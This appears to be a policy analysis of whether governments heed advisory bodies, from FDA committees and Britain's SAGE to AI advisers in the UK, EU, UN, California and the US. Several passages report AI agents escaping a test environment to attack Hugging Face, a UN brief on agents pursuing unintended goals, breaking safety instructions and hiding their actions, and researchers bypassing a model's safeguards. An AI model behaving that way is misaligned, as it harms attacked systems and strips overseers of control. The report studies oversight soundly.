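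*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, interprets this pattern as a strategy in which the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids calling them back before a controversial reversal. This resembles Boswell's idea of legitimising use, but the review infers the motive from figures that would look the same if the FDA had only wanted to save time. Committee meetings take months to prepare, and many drugs may not raise a question that needs outside experts.

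### SAGE and the British lockdowns

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised ministers on COVID-19 when delaying by a week could matter more than which measure they chose. The chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, chaired SAGE, which reported to the government's emergency committee. In the early months, ministers said they were "following the science". SAGE's remit was scientific and technical advice, so it was not supposed to weigh the epidemic against the economy or choose a policy.

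The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on core decision-making in November 2025. It credited SAGE with producing good advice at great speed, but found that the government had not given it clear objectives, which limited what the advice could achieve. For example, if the aim of a lockdown is to keep the number of patients below the number of hospital beds, modellers can estimate when it should start. If the aim is to prevent as many infections as possible, it should start much earlier. Scientists who don't know which aim ministers have chosen must either guess or give a date for each, in which case ministers still have to make the choice they hoped the scientists would settle.

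The inquiry summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". It cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown on 16 March 2020, a week before the actual one, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved without an order, because many were already staying at home.

The advisers had some part in the delay. *The Role of Scientific Expertise in COVID-19 Policy-making* (Hodges, Caperchione and colleagues, 2022) cites criticism that SAGE had supported a "slow and gradualist" approach. Jeremy Farrar, a SAGE member, later wrote that parts of the government's plan had looked dangerously inadequate at a SAGE meeting on 10 March. If the criticism is right, ministers were late partly because they followed the advice fairly closely in those weeks, and a high acceptance rate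 would not have shown that their decisions were sound.

On 21 September 2020, SAGE advised a two-week "circuit-breaker" lockdown because infections and hospital admissions were rising again. The government refused, then imposed a lockdown in November. A researcher checking the outcome in mid-October would have recorded that ministers rejected the advice, but by the end of November might have recorded that they followed it. A few weeks rarely change the meaning of a decision about a drug, but when an epidemic doubles every week or two, a measure taken six weeks late is not equivalent to the one advised.

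### A widening gap in four countries

Hodges and colleagues compared Britain with Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, using government documents, publications by health authorities and scientific bodies, and press reports up to early 2022. They found that, broadly, politicians in all four countries relied heavily on medical experts early in the pandemic, when they had to justify drastic restrictions and knew little about the virus. The gap between advice and decisions grew later.

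They give several reasons for the change. Early on, nearly everyone accepted that protecting health came first, but later the harm to schools, businesses and ordinary life carried more weight. Experts from other disciplines joined the debate and gave conflicting advice, so politicians could "shop around" for the view that suited them. The public also grew tired of restrictions. In Germany, advisers had especially little influence for a while after the autumn 2021 election, because the outgoing government was reluctant to make strict decisions and its successor had not yet taken office.

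The paper also notes that governments rely on experts more for unpopular decisions than for popular ones. A government that wants to close shops needs experts to justify it, so it listens to them and quotes them. It can expect reopening to be popular without their support, so it tends to reopen faster than its advisers would like. This could explain why scientists seemed powerful in March 2020 and weak a year later, even if ministers' respect for science hadn't changed.

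Advisers and governments may also have agreed less in the early months than it appeared. Hodges and colleagues report that experts appointed by the Italian government rarely expressed opinions that conflicted with its decisions, and that members of the Dutch OMT at first refrained from recommending the stricter measures they preferred because they expected public resistance. These advisers resemble the cautious body in the example above.

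The study is an interpretation of events. It doesn't compare each piece of advice with what the government did, so it can't show how much the gap widened or when. It also covers only four western European countries. Still, Dutch investigators reached a similar conclusion about their own country from different evidence, which makes the pattern more believable.

### Replacing the advisers

A government that dislikes the advice it receives can also replace its advisers. In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends who should receive which vaccines. The committee's membership matters because its recommendations, though non-binding, help determine which vaccines health insurers and a federal programme for children must pay for.

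Kennedy said he dismissed the members because conflicts of interest had turned the committee into little more than a "rubber stamp" for vaccines, and only replacing all of them could restore public trust. His department also pointed out that without the dismissals, the administration could not have appointed a majority of the members until 2028. He named eight replacements within two days.

Conflicts of interest are a legitimate reason to remove an adviser, and the experts on any vaccine have often worked with its manufacturer. But conflicts differ from member to member, so a minister concerned about them would normally examine each member's ties before deciding. The remark about the majority concerns who controls the committee's votes, and it would make sense whether or not the old members had conflicts. An elected government can argue that it has a right to advisers who share its outlook,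 but parents and doctors who don't share it may trust the new committee less.

The acceptance rate may well go up after a replacement like this. If the minister picks members who already agree with the minister's plans, the government can follow all of their advice without changing those plans.

The FDA, by contrast, used its committees less that same year. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that George Tidmarsh, then the agency's head of drug evaluation, wanted to stop asking experts to vote on individual medicines. "I don't think they're needed," he said. He also considered the reviews redundant and a lot of work for companies and the agency, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Another FDA official told reporters that committees were costly and slow and that their members "do not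 do their homework", according to National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*.

New panels took over part of the committees' work. The National Center for Health Research's *FDA Leaders Moving to Abandon Advisory Committee Reviews of Specific New Drugs* describes them as groups of scientists whom FDA commissioner Marty Makary handpicked because they supported his views on subjects such as antidepressants and hormone therapy. The older committees had to deliberate in public, and the agency traditionally vetted their members for expertise and bias. The FDA did become more open in another way when it began publishing its drug rejection letters.

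In 2025 the agency went against 3 of its committees' 7 votes, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies that BioSpace reported. Between 2020 and 2024 it went against 16% of votes. If the underlying rate had stayed at 16%, there would still have been about a 9% chance of three or more disagreements in seven votes. The fall in the number of meetings is better evidence of a change in policy.

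On 30 April 2026, the FDA held its first committee meeting on a drug in nine months, and the members voted 6–3 against one cancer medicine and 7–1 for another, according to McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. Makary left in May, and his temporary successors convened more experts that summer. These experts voted 10–3 for a skin cancer therapy that the FDA had already rejected twice. The agency's own reviewers had called the therapy's trial impossible to interpret. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust after Makary* reported in August that the FDA's decision date had passed without an announcement.

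### When governments follow the advice

Of the conditions that make governments more likely to follow advice, agreement among the advisers has the best statistical support. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a recommendation when the committee was divided. In 2018, a committee supported the drug volanesorsen by only 12 votes to 8, and the FDA never approved it. Their finding is an association across several hundred meetings, far more than any study of crisis advice can offer. But a nearly unanimous vote often means that the trial results were clear, and clear results might have led the agency to the same decision without a committee. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the FDA will follow the advice. It approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after an almost unanimous vote against it.

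Governments also seem more willing to follow advice that is inexpensive to carry out. Featherston and colleagues read the letters about recommendations where the NTSB had found the FAA's response unacceptable. The word "cost" appeared in the letters about 90 of these recommendations, and references to cost-benefit analysis appeared for at least 29. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, explained that his agency had to show that an expensive rule was worth the money, while the NTSB could recommend whatever it saw fit. The asymmetry that Hodges and colleagues observed fits a similar explanation, if governments also avoid advice that is politically difficult. The evidence from the letters is only suggestive, because the journalists did not search those about accepted recommendations, where "cost" may be just as common.

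Governments are more likely to follow advice when the person who receives it can act on it alone and at once. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March and says the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. It added 50 recommendations in its final report early in 2026. Six months later, it complained that the country was "no closer" to closing many of the gaps and that Congress had gone into recess without passing a final bill. This contrast comes from one accident, and the urgent advice may also have been the easiest to carry out. But the Dutch Societal Impact Team also had its clearest effects on narrow questions with a deadline.

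The evidence that public attention makes governments follow advice is weak. Zhang and colleagues found that neither media coverage of a committee's meeting nor statements by members of the public at the meeting were associated with the chance that the FDA would depart from the committee's advice. Nearly all of these meetings were public, though, so the study couldn't compare open advice with secret advice. Coverage may also push an agency toward the advice in some cases and away from it in others, as when patients campaign for a drug that a committee has voted against, and these opposing effects would cancel out in the average.

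## Have the British, European, UN and Californian advisory bodies on AI been heeded?

The best-documented effects of these bodies are on the questions officials ask and on legislation. In November 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions that its scientific advisers had helped write. California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025 that followed much of what the governor's experts had proposed, though the law's sponsor had wanted similar rules before the experts reported. A United Nations panel drew attention to AI agents that had escaped from a test, but the most prominent government response came on the same day as the panel's report, too soon for the report to have caused it. None of these cases involved a government decision to delay or restrict a particular model.

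The bodies also differ in what they can see and in whether anyone has to answer them.

| Body | Task | Access to models | Publication | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests frontier models for the British government | Only if the company agrees | Selected results | None |
| EU scientific panel | Advises the officials who supervise general-purpose models, and can send them alerts | Company documents, if those officials approve the request | Opinions and recommendations, except for secrets | Officials must act on an alert or close it |
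| UN scientific panel | Assesses the science of AI for the UN's members | No right of access | Reports and short briefs | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarises research on the risks of general-purpose AI | No right of access | The full report | None |
| California's expert group | Proposed principles for state policy | No right of access | A draft and a final report | None |

### The UK AI Security Institute

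AISI is part of the British government's technology department. It can test a model before release only if the company agrees, and the company decides how early the testers get the model and whether they can switch off its safeguards. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and ministers but can't delay the release.

Voluntary access also gives AISI a reason to settle problems in private, because a company that expects an embarrassing report may offer less time with its next model or a more limited version of it. Settling privately may be the quickest way to get a flaw repaired, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence of what the institute achieved and members of parliament with less to ask ministers about.

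Some of the better evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had reported weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports had led it to fix its products. If the fixes addressed the faults AISI had found, OpenAI heeded AISI's advice, although it also had an interest in showing that it works well with governments. AISI advised the company directly, with no need for a minister to take part, which is a different kind of influence from changing a government's decision.

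In 2026, AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The effect of these evaluations is hard to trace, because both companies also test their own models and may restrict them for their own reasons. If the National Cyber Security Centre warned businesses or the Bank of England questioned banks about their defences, either might be reacting to a company's announcement or to press coverage rather than to AISI's findings.

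It is unclear whether either evaluation changed the terms of a release or an official decision. Even a warning clearly based on AISI's work would mainly help possible victims prepare. That could be very valuable, since a utility that repairs its software in time is safer whatever the company does, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has given its advisers a formal way to start a regulatory procedure. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the office, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's tasks include alerting the office to systemic risks, helping develop evaluation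 methods and advising on which models the strictest rules should cover. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

Member states had a large say in the panel's composition, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). They had to approve the panel's rules, and they pressed the Commission to include national quotas. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country could supply someone with deep knowledge of frontier models, and he wanted more people who had tested such models from outside the companies that develop them.

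The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the experts to be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and allows no more than three from any one country. According to the nationalities on the Commission's membership list, 11 of the 60 experts come from elsewhere, one short of the maximum. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Adam Gleave, the British head of the AI safety organisation FAR AI.

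The experts serve in a personal capacity and are not allowed to work for an AI provider, but they may hold strong opinions on policy. El Cronista's *UN* reported that Moës and Gleave spoke at a New York conference in September 2026 where scientists, lawmakers and campaigners called for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms. Experts can judge evidence well without being neutral on policy, but a company facing an alert could cite such appearances to argue that the panel leans towards caution.

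### What the panel can find out

The panel has no direct access to models. If it wants documents from a company, at least a third of its members (20 of 60) must authorise the request. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it approves, the Commission can ask the company for the documents.

Only the rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors may read the answer, and only for a limited time. This protects trade secrets, but the other 57 members might have to vote on an alert without having seen the most important evidence, relying instead on their three colleagues.

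The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. Those experts would then examine the model much more closely, but the Commission decides whether to appoint them.

### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the panel to the AI Office. The procedure combines the AI Act with the 2025 regulation:

1. The panel needs reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" to the EU, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. These grounds are in the European Union's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024). Under the second ground, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.
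2. The members vote. An alert needs a simple majority of the whole panel, so at least 31 of the 60 must support it. The alert must identify a contact at the company and set out the facts and reasons behind the suspicion.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure system. The AI Office has two weeks to process it, but it can ask for more information, and the two weeks count only from the day the alert is complete.
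4. The AI Office decides whether to take any of the measures that the Act allows. If it decides against them, it closes the alert. If it goes ahead, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.
5. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and ask the company to reduce the risk. The Act also lets it ask a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission on these measures.

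The panel can therefore force a decision but cannot control its outcome. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but does not have to. The duty to decide is also weaker than the duty that backs the European Systemic Risk Board's recommendations. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it rejects the panel's request for information, but does not require reasons for closing an alert.

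Members may prepare an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask, which makes it harder for officials to control them by choosing the questions. But the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the office has requested. The members, most of whom work at universities, would have to investigate a suspected danger unpaid and in their own time, while they could earn a fee for helping the office with a template. The sixty experts may be committed enough to investigate anyway, but the incentive favours the office's priorities.

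The procedure is also slow compared with a product launch. Suppose the panel hears of the water-utility result four days before the release. Even if 31 members agree on the first day, the AI Office can take two weeks to process the alert, and the company can release the model in the meantime. If the panel first needs documents from the company, it may wait two weeks for the Commission to decide whether to request them. The office can move faster in an emergency, but the regulation does not require it to.

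It is also unclear how far the AI Act covers a model still being tested. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing unless the model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, an alert is better suited to restricting a model after release than to delaying its release.

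### Has the panel issued an alert?

There is no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert by late November 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year before its full powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. But the panel did not exist until June 2026, so it could not have issued any for the first ten months of that year-long period.

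In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. More than 700 agents joined the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic reported similar incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, then called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss the loss of control over models.

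The panel met again on 23 November, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes discussions of evaluations, cyber risk, biological and other weapons, and loss of control, but mentions no alert. That doesn't rule one out, because the regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations but doesn't mention alerts by name. The AI Office could conceivably receive an alert and close it without telling the public. The experts must keep information confidential, so they could then do little to show that the office had ignored them.

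The panel may also have seen no need for an alert, which would have required 31 votes. An alert is meant to make the Commission look at a danger, and the Commission's AI Office was already doing that by October.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel's clearest contribution is to the Commission's questions about these incidents. The Commission says that, after the special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU, and the changes they had since made to their risk assessments and safety practices.

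Punto Informatico goes further and attributes the requests to the experts' advice. The dates make this doubtful for the first requests. On 9 October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had already confirmed sending requests to more than 30 AI companies, and that Virkkunen had now named OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Virkkunen later said that these first requests covered outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market, the same subjects Punto Informatico describes. The Commission's account of the panel's help fits only the specific questions about the incidents, which went out on 6 November, four weeks after the special meeting.

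The Commission also had other reasons to ask. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that both companies had told the Commission about incidents before they became public. Officials were already considering a formal follow-up at the end of July, more than two months before the special meeting. By November, Virkkunen was complaining that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. The Commission would probably have sent further questions without the panel, though perhaps less searching ones.

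By the definition used here, the Commission seems to have heeded the panel on the content of a request, but not on any deployment decision. Outsiders can't tell how much the experts contributed, because the Commission hasn't said which questions were theirs. Any regulator would have asked how many incidents there were and whether Europe was affected. The question about changes to risk assessments seems more likely to have come from people who know how the companies test their models, but AI Office staff could also have thought of it.

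The panel has no powers of its own, but a company has to answer its questions when the AI Office adopts them in a formal request. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the fines also apply to incomplete information.

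The answers may not lead to anything. Virkkunen told reporters on 9 November that requests for information are always the first step and that the Commission could also open investigations. If the Commission later restricts a model because of an answer to one of the panel's questions, the panel will have indirectly influenced a deployment decision. An observer would need to know who wrote the question to establish this.

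### The Advisory Forum

The AI Act also created an Advisory Forum, which is easy to confuse with the scientific panel but represents a much wider range of interests. Its 174 members come from companies, civil society and universities, and the European Commission chose them from more than 700 applications. They advise on the whole Act, including technical standards. They give opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks but, unlike the panel, can't send a qualified alert.

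The Forum had barely begun work by the end of 2026. It first met in June, and at its second meeting, on 16 November, it elected two co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the AI Office presented possible subjects for advice, and that members discussed AI companions or AI agents in small groups. It mentions no formal opinion, so there is no formal advice yet to compare with a decision.

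A forum like this might help the Commission understand how a rule would affect hospitals or small firms, which 60 technical experts could overlook. It resembles the social side of the Dutch pandemic advice in that respect. But it includes companies with a direct interest in the outcome. It also has 174 members and advises only when asked, so it is poorly suited to a decision due within days.

### The UN panel and its brief on the OpenAI incident

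The United Nations panel has a wider audience than the EU's but weaker ties to anyone who can act on its advice. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts come from all regions and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The nominees included a research head at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. The EU's rules would have excluded both. Company researchers have knowledge that outsiders lack, but their presence makes it easier to question the panel's independence.

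The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. This was very fast for an international science panel. The brief was published in an unedited version in time for the General Assembly, when many heads of government were in New York.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says the incident combined three conditions: AI agents with a goal their developers had not intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them. The panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It considered it more serious that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict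 a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

The panel's announcement cites practices in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and calls for new safeguards for both the AI and the system around it. It doesn't recommend a particular law or specify which government should introduce the safeguards, or by when. A minister could therefore endorse the brief without promising anything, as Dutch ministers did when the Societal Impact Team urged them to promote a healthy lifestyle.

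*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel's brief treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a problem with the model's goals, and neglected the company's legal liability. It also criticises the panel's own lack of openness. The first criticism is partly unfair, because the brief lists ordinary security failures. A passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* mentions network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and incident response.

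Still, the emphasis matters for what governments do next. If the main problem is careless security, a regulator can fine the company or a court can award damages under existing law. If the main problem is that nobody knows how to train agents reliably, a fine won't solve it, and governments might fund more research or restrict the most capable agents. Both explanations can be true of the same incident. Even with a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", as *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) quotes it, the panel influences which policies look sensible when it decides which cause deserves more attention.

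### How governments responded to the brief

On the day the panel released its brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction, insight and control. The leaders of Finland and Norway led the initiative. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the declaration and strongly supported the brief. He also highlighted the declaration's call for governments to consider an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

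The declaration is weak evidence that governments heeded the panel. Diplomats from 22 countries rarely agree on a text in one day, so they had probably settled most of the declaration before the brief came out. Panel members may have spoken to the diplomats earlier, but the attack on Hugging Face had been public since July and could have prompted both documents.

The United States could affect the companies most directly, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both American. President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI in his address to the General Assembly, El Cronista reported. He was rejecting international regulation in general, not necessarily the brief, whose findings could equally support national rules. But a UN panel depends on governments being willing to listen to the UN, and the US government was not.

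The UN panel's next opportunity to influence governments is the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance in New York in May 2027. Its findings should inform that meeting, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. Governments could respond to specific points there, but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so even if the findings were well received, a national government would still have to act on them.

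### The contrast with the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations and is even less closely tied to any particular decision. The UN panel also avoids prescribing laws, but its brief examined a single event while governments were still reacting to it, and its announcement warned that the traditional model of safeguards was "unravelling".

The Safety Report summarizes evidence without recommending policy, so experts from countries that disagree about regulation can still contribute to it. If it recommended that every government license frontier models, some of those countries would probably withdraw before publication.

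The report's influence is easier to trace among other advisers than among governments. The Californian experts, for example, took their definition of artificial general intelligence from it. This effect is small, but it shows how such a report can gradually shape decisions, as Carol Weiss described. If advisers in several countries use the same definitions and evidence, their governments can at least discuss the same issues.

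Some of the same people advise several of these bodies. Bengio led the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and reviewed the draft of the Californian report. Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage also reviewed that draft and now sit on the EU panel. Agreement between the bodies is therefore less independent than it looks. The overlap is understandable, since governments want the best-known experts, and it can help good ideas spread quickly.

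### California's expert report

California is the best case for comparing advice with a finished law. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The same month, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to help the state develop a better approach. They published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version that June.

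*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) did not argue for or against any particular bill. It offered eight principles that officials "could consider" when they wrote new laws. Several are too general to test, since hardly any legislator would object to balancing the benefits of AI against its risks or to using a broad range of evidence. Others concern specific measures whose presence in a law can be checked, such as protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

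Newsom signed SB 53, a new bill by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. The table compares it with the experts' more specific principles and with the bill Newsom vetoed a year earlier.

| Subject | Experts' report, June 2025 | SB 53, signed September 2025 | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness about safety | Companies should reveal more about their safety practices and tests before release | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on new frontier models | Developers would have had to publish an edited version of their safety plan |
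| Outside evaluation | Third-party evaluation, with legal protection for the evaluators | Large developers must disclose the role of outside evaluators, but need no independent audit | Annual independent audits |
| Whistleblowers | Clear protection | Protection for staff who report serious dangers | Similar protection |
| Incidents | A system for reporting harm after release | Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days | Developers would have had to report incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours |
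| Coverage | Thresholds that suit the purpose of the rule and can change over time | A computing threshold, heavier duties for companies with large revenues, and a yearly review of the definitions | Thresholds for computing power and training cost |

SB 53 follows the report on most of these subjects, but Wiener had proposed much the same measures before Newsom appointed the experts (see the last column), so the report can't have given him those ideas. Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in New York and Illinois were also considering bills to make companies publish safety protocols and undergo yearly audits. By 2025, these proposals were familiar to anyone who worked on AI legislation.

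The report has a stronger claim to have influenced SB 53. The bill already protected whistleblowers before the experts published even their draft. Wiener added the main transparency and incident-reporting duties in July 2025, a few weeks after the final report, and said he was drawing on its recommendations. The change between versions is good evidence of influence. The experts seem to have affected when Wiener revived these ideas and how he presented them.

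They may have had more influence on Newsom, who had already vetoed one AI safety bill and could veto this one. After that veto, he needed a reason to sign, and a report from experts he had chosen gave him one. His office presented SB 53 as building on their work. In Boswell's terms, this would be a substantiating use of expertise, since the report supported a policy that some politicians already preferred. The report could still have been decisive if Newsom would otherwise have hesitated.

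A simpler explanation for Newsom's signature is that SB 53 left out much of what companies had disliked in the earlier bill, including a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. He might have signed such a moderate bill without any report, though nobody outside his office knows. The experts may also have made the moderate version more attractive to Wiener by showing him what the governor was likely to accept.

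SB 53 reflects the experts' advice least on outside evaluation. The experts had called third-party evaluations a key tool for openness and proposed legal protection for evaluators. The law only requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, so a company can comply by stating that it used none. Because the experts' report had endorsed no bill and set no minimum, legislators could still present this requirement as consistent with the report's principles.

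## Did the American testing center influence the decisions on frontier models in 2026?

The American testing center had no visible influence on the US government's decision to suspend Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although its tests may have helped bring the model back. Researchers at Amazon, rather than government testers, reported the weakness that prompted the suspension, and a small group around President Trump seems to have decided how to respond. The center was part of the department that issued the order, so its findings could have made a large difference if anyone had acted on them.

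### The center in spring 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick described it as a place where someone could check whether a model was safe, and added that "we're not going to regulate it".

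Companies let the center test their models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI announced theirs in August 2024, and the center later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

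The testers often received model versions with weakened safeguards or none, so they could measure the underlying model's capabilities. Staff from other agencies could join the evaluations, and a taskforce of national security experts from across the government regularly gave feedback. The center could therefore inform the security agencies about a model without publishing anything.

According to Transformer's July 2026 analysis *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, neither federal officials nor the companies had any legal duty to act on the center's findings, and no statute set out its responsibilities. Its agreements with the companies aimed at "voluntary product improvements".

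Sources differ on the center's funding. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published on 8 November, gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the British institute, AISI. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times that amount. These ratios imply similar AISI budgets, roughly $80 million and $90 million, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to count the loan. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the center.

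AISI has closer links to decision-makers than CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. CAISI did have expertise. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But the center had less access to the people who would use that expertise.

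According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that the British testers were more useful to the companies, but it isn't conclusive. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, so the companies may have been unable to publish some of its findings. The two institutes also have a memorandum on sharing research and tests, so one may have helped find a weakness that the other reported.

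### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and sold it to the public. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

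| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 worldwide and Mythos 5 to its partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again |

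Export controls normally restrict what a company may supply to foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off American users as well. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government's intervention had led a company to suspend general access to a model.

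The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon sold access to the model through its cloud service and worked with Anthropic on the defensive programme for Mythos 5, so it was not an obvious opponent of the model.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision. Transformer calls it the outcome of a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, former AI czar David Sacks, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Transformer also cites a Politico report that names seven officials who took part in the early discussions. They include National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the Commerce official responsible for export controls, but not CAISI's director, Chris Fall.

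Fall did have a part in what followed. He reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, and on the Monday after the first White House discussions he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Transformer also reports that his staff seem to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, but concludes that these tests had little influence on what happened.

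That conclusion rests on press reports about closed meetings. But the reports are fairly specific about who took part, and none describes a CAISI result prompting the order. Amazon's report is enough to explain the timing, so the center probably didn't cause the suspension. It is unknown whether its staff argued against the suspension.

### What the government and Anthropic said

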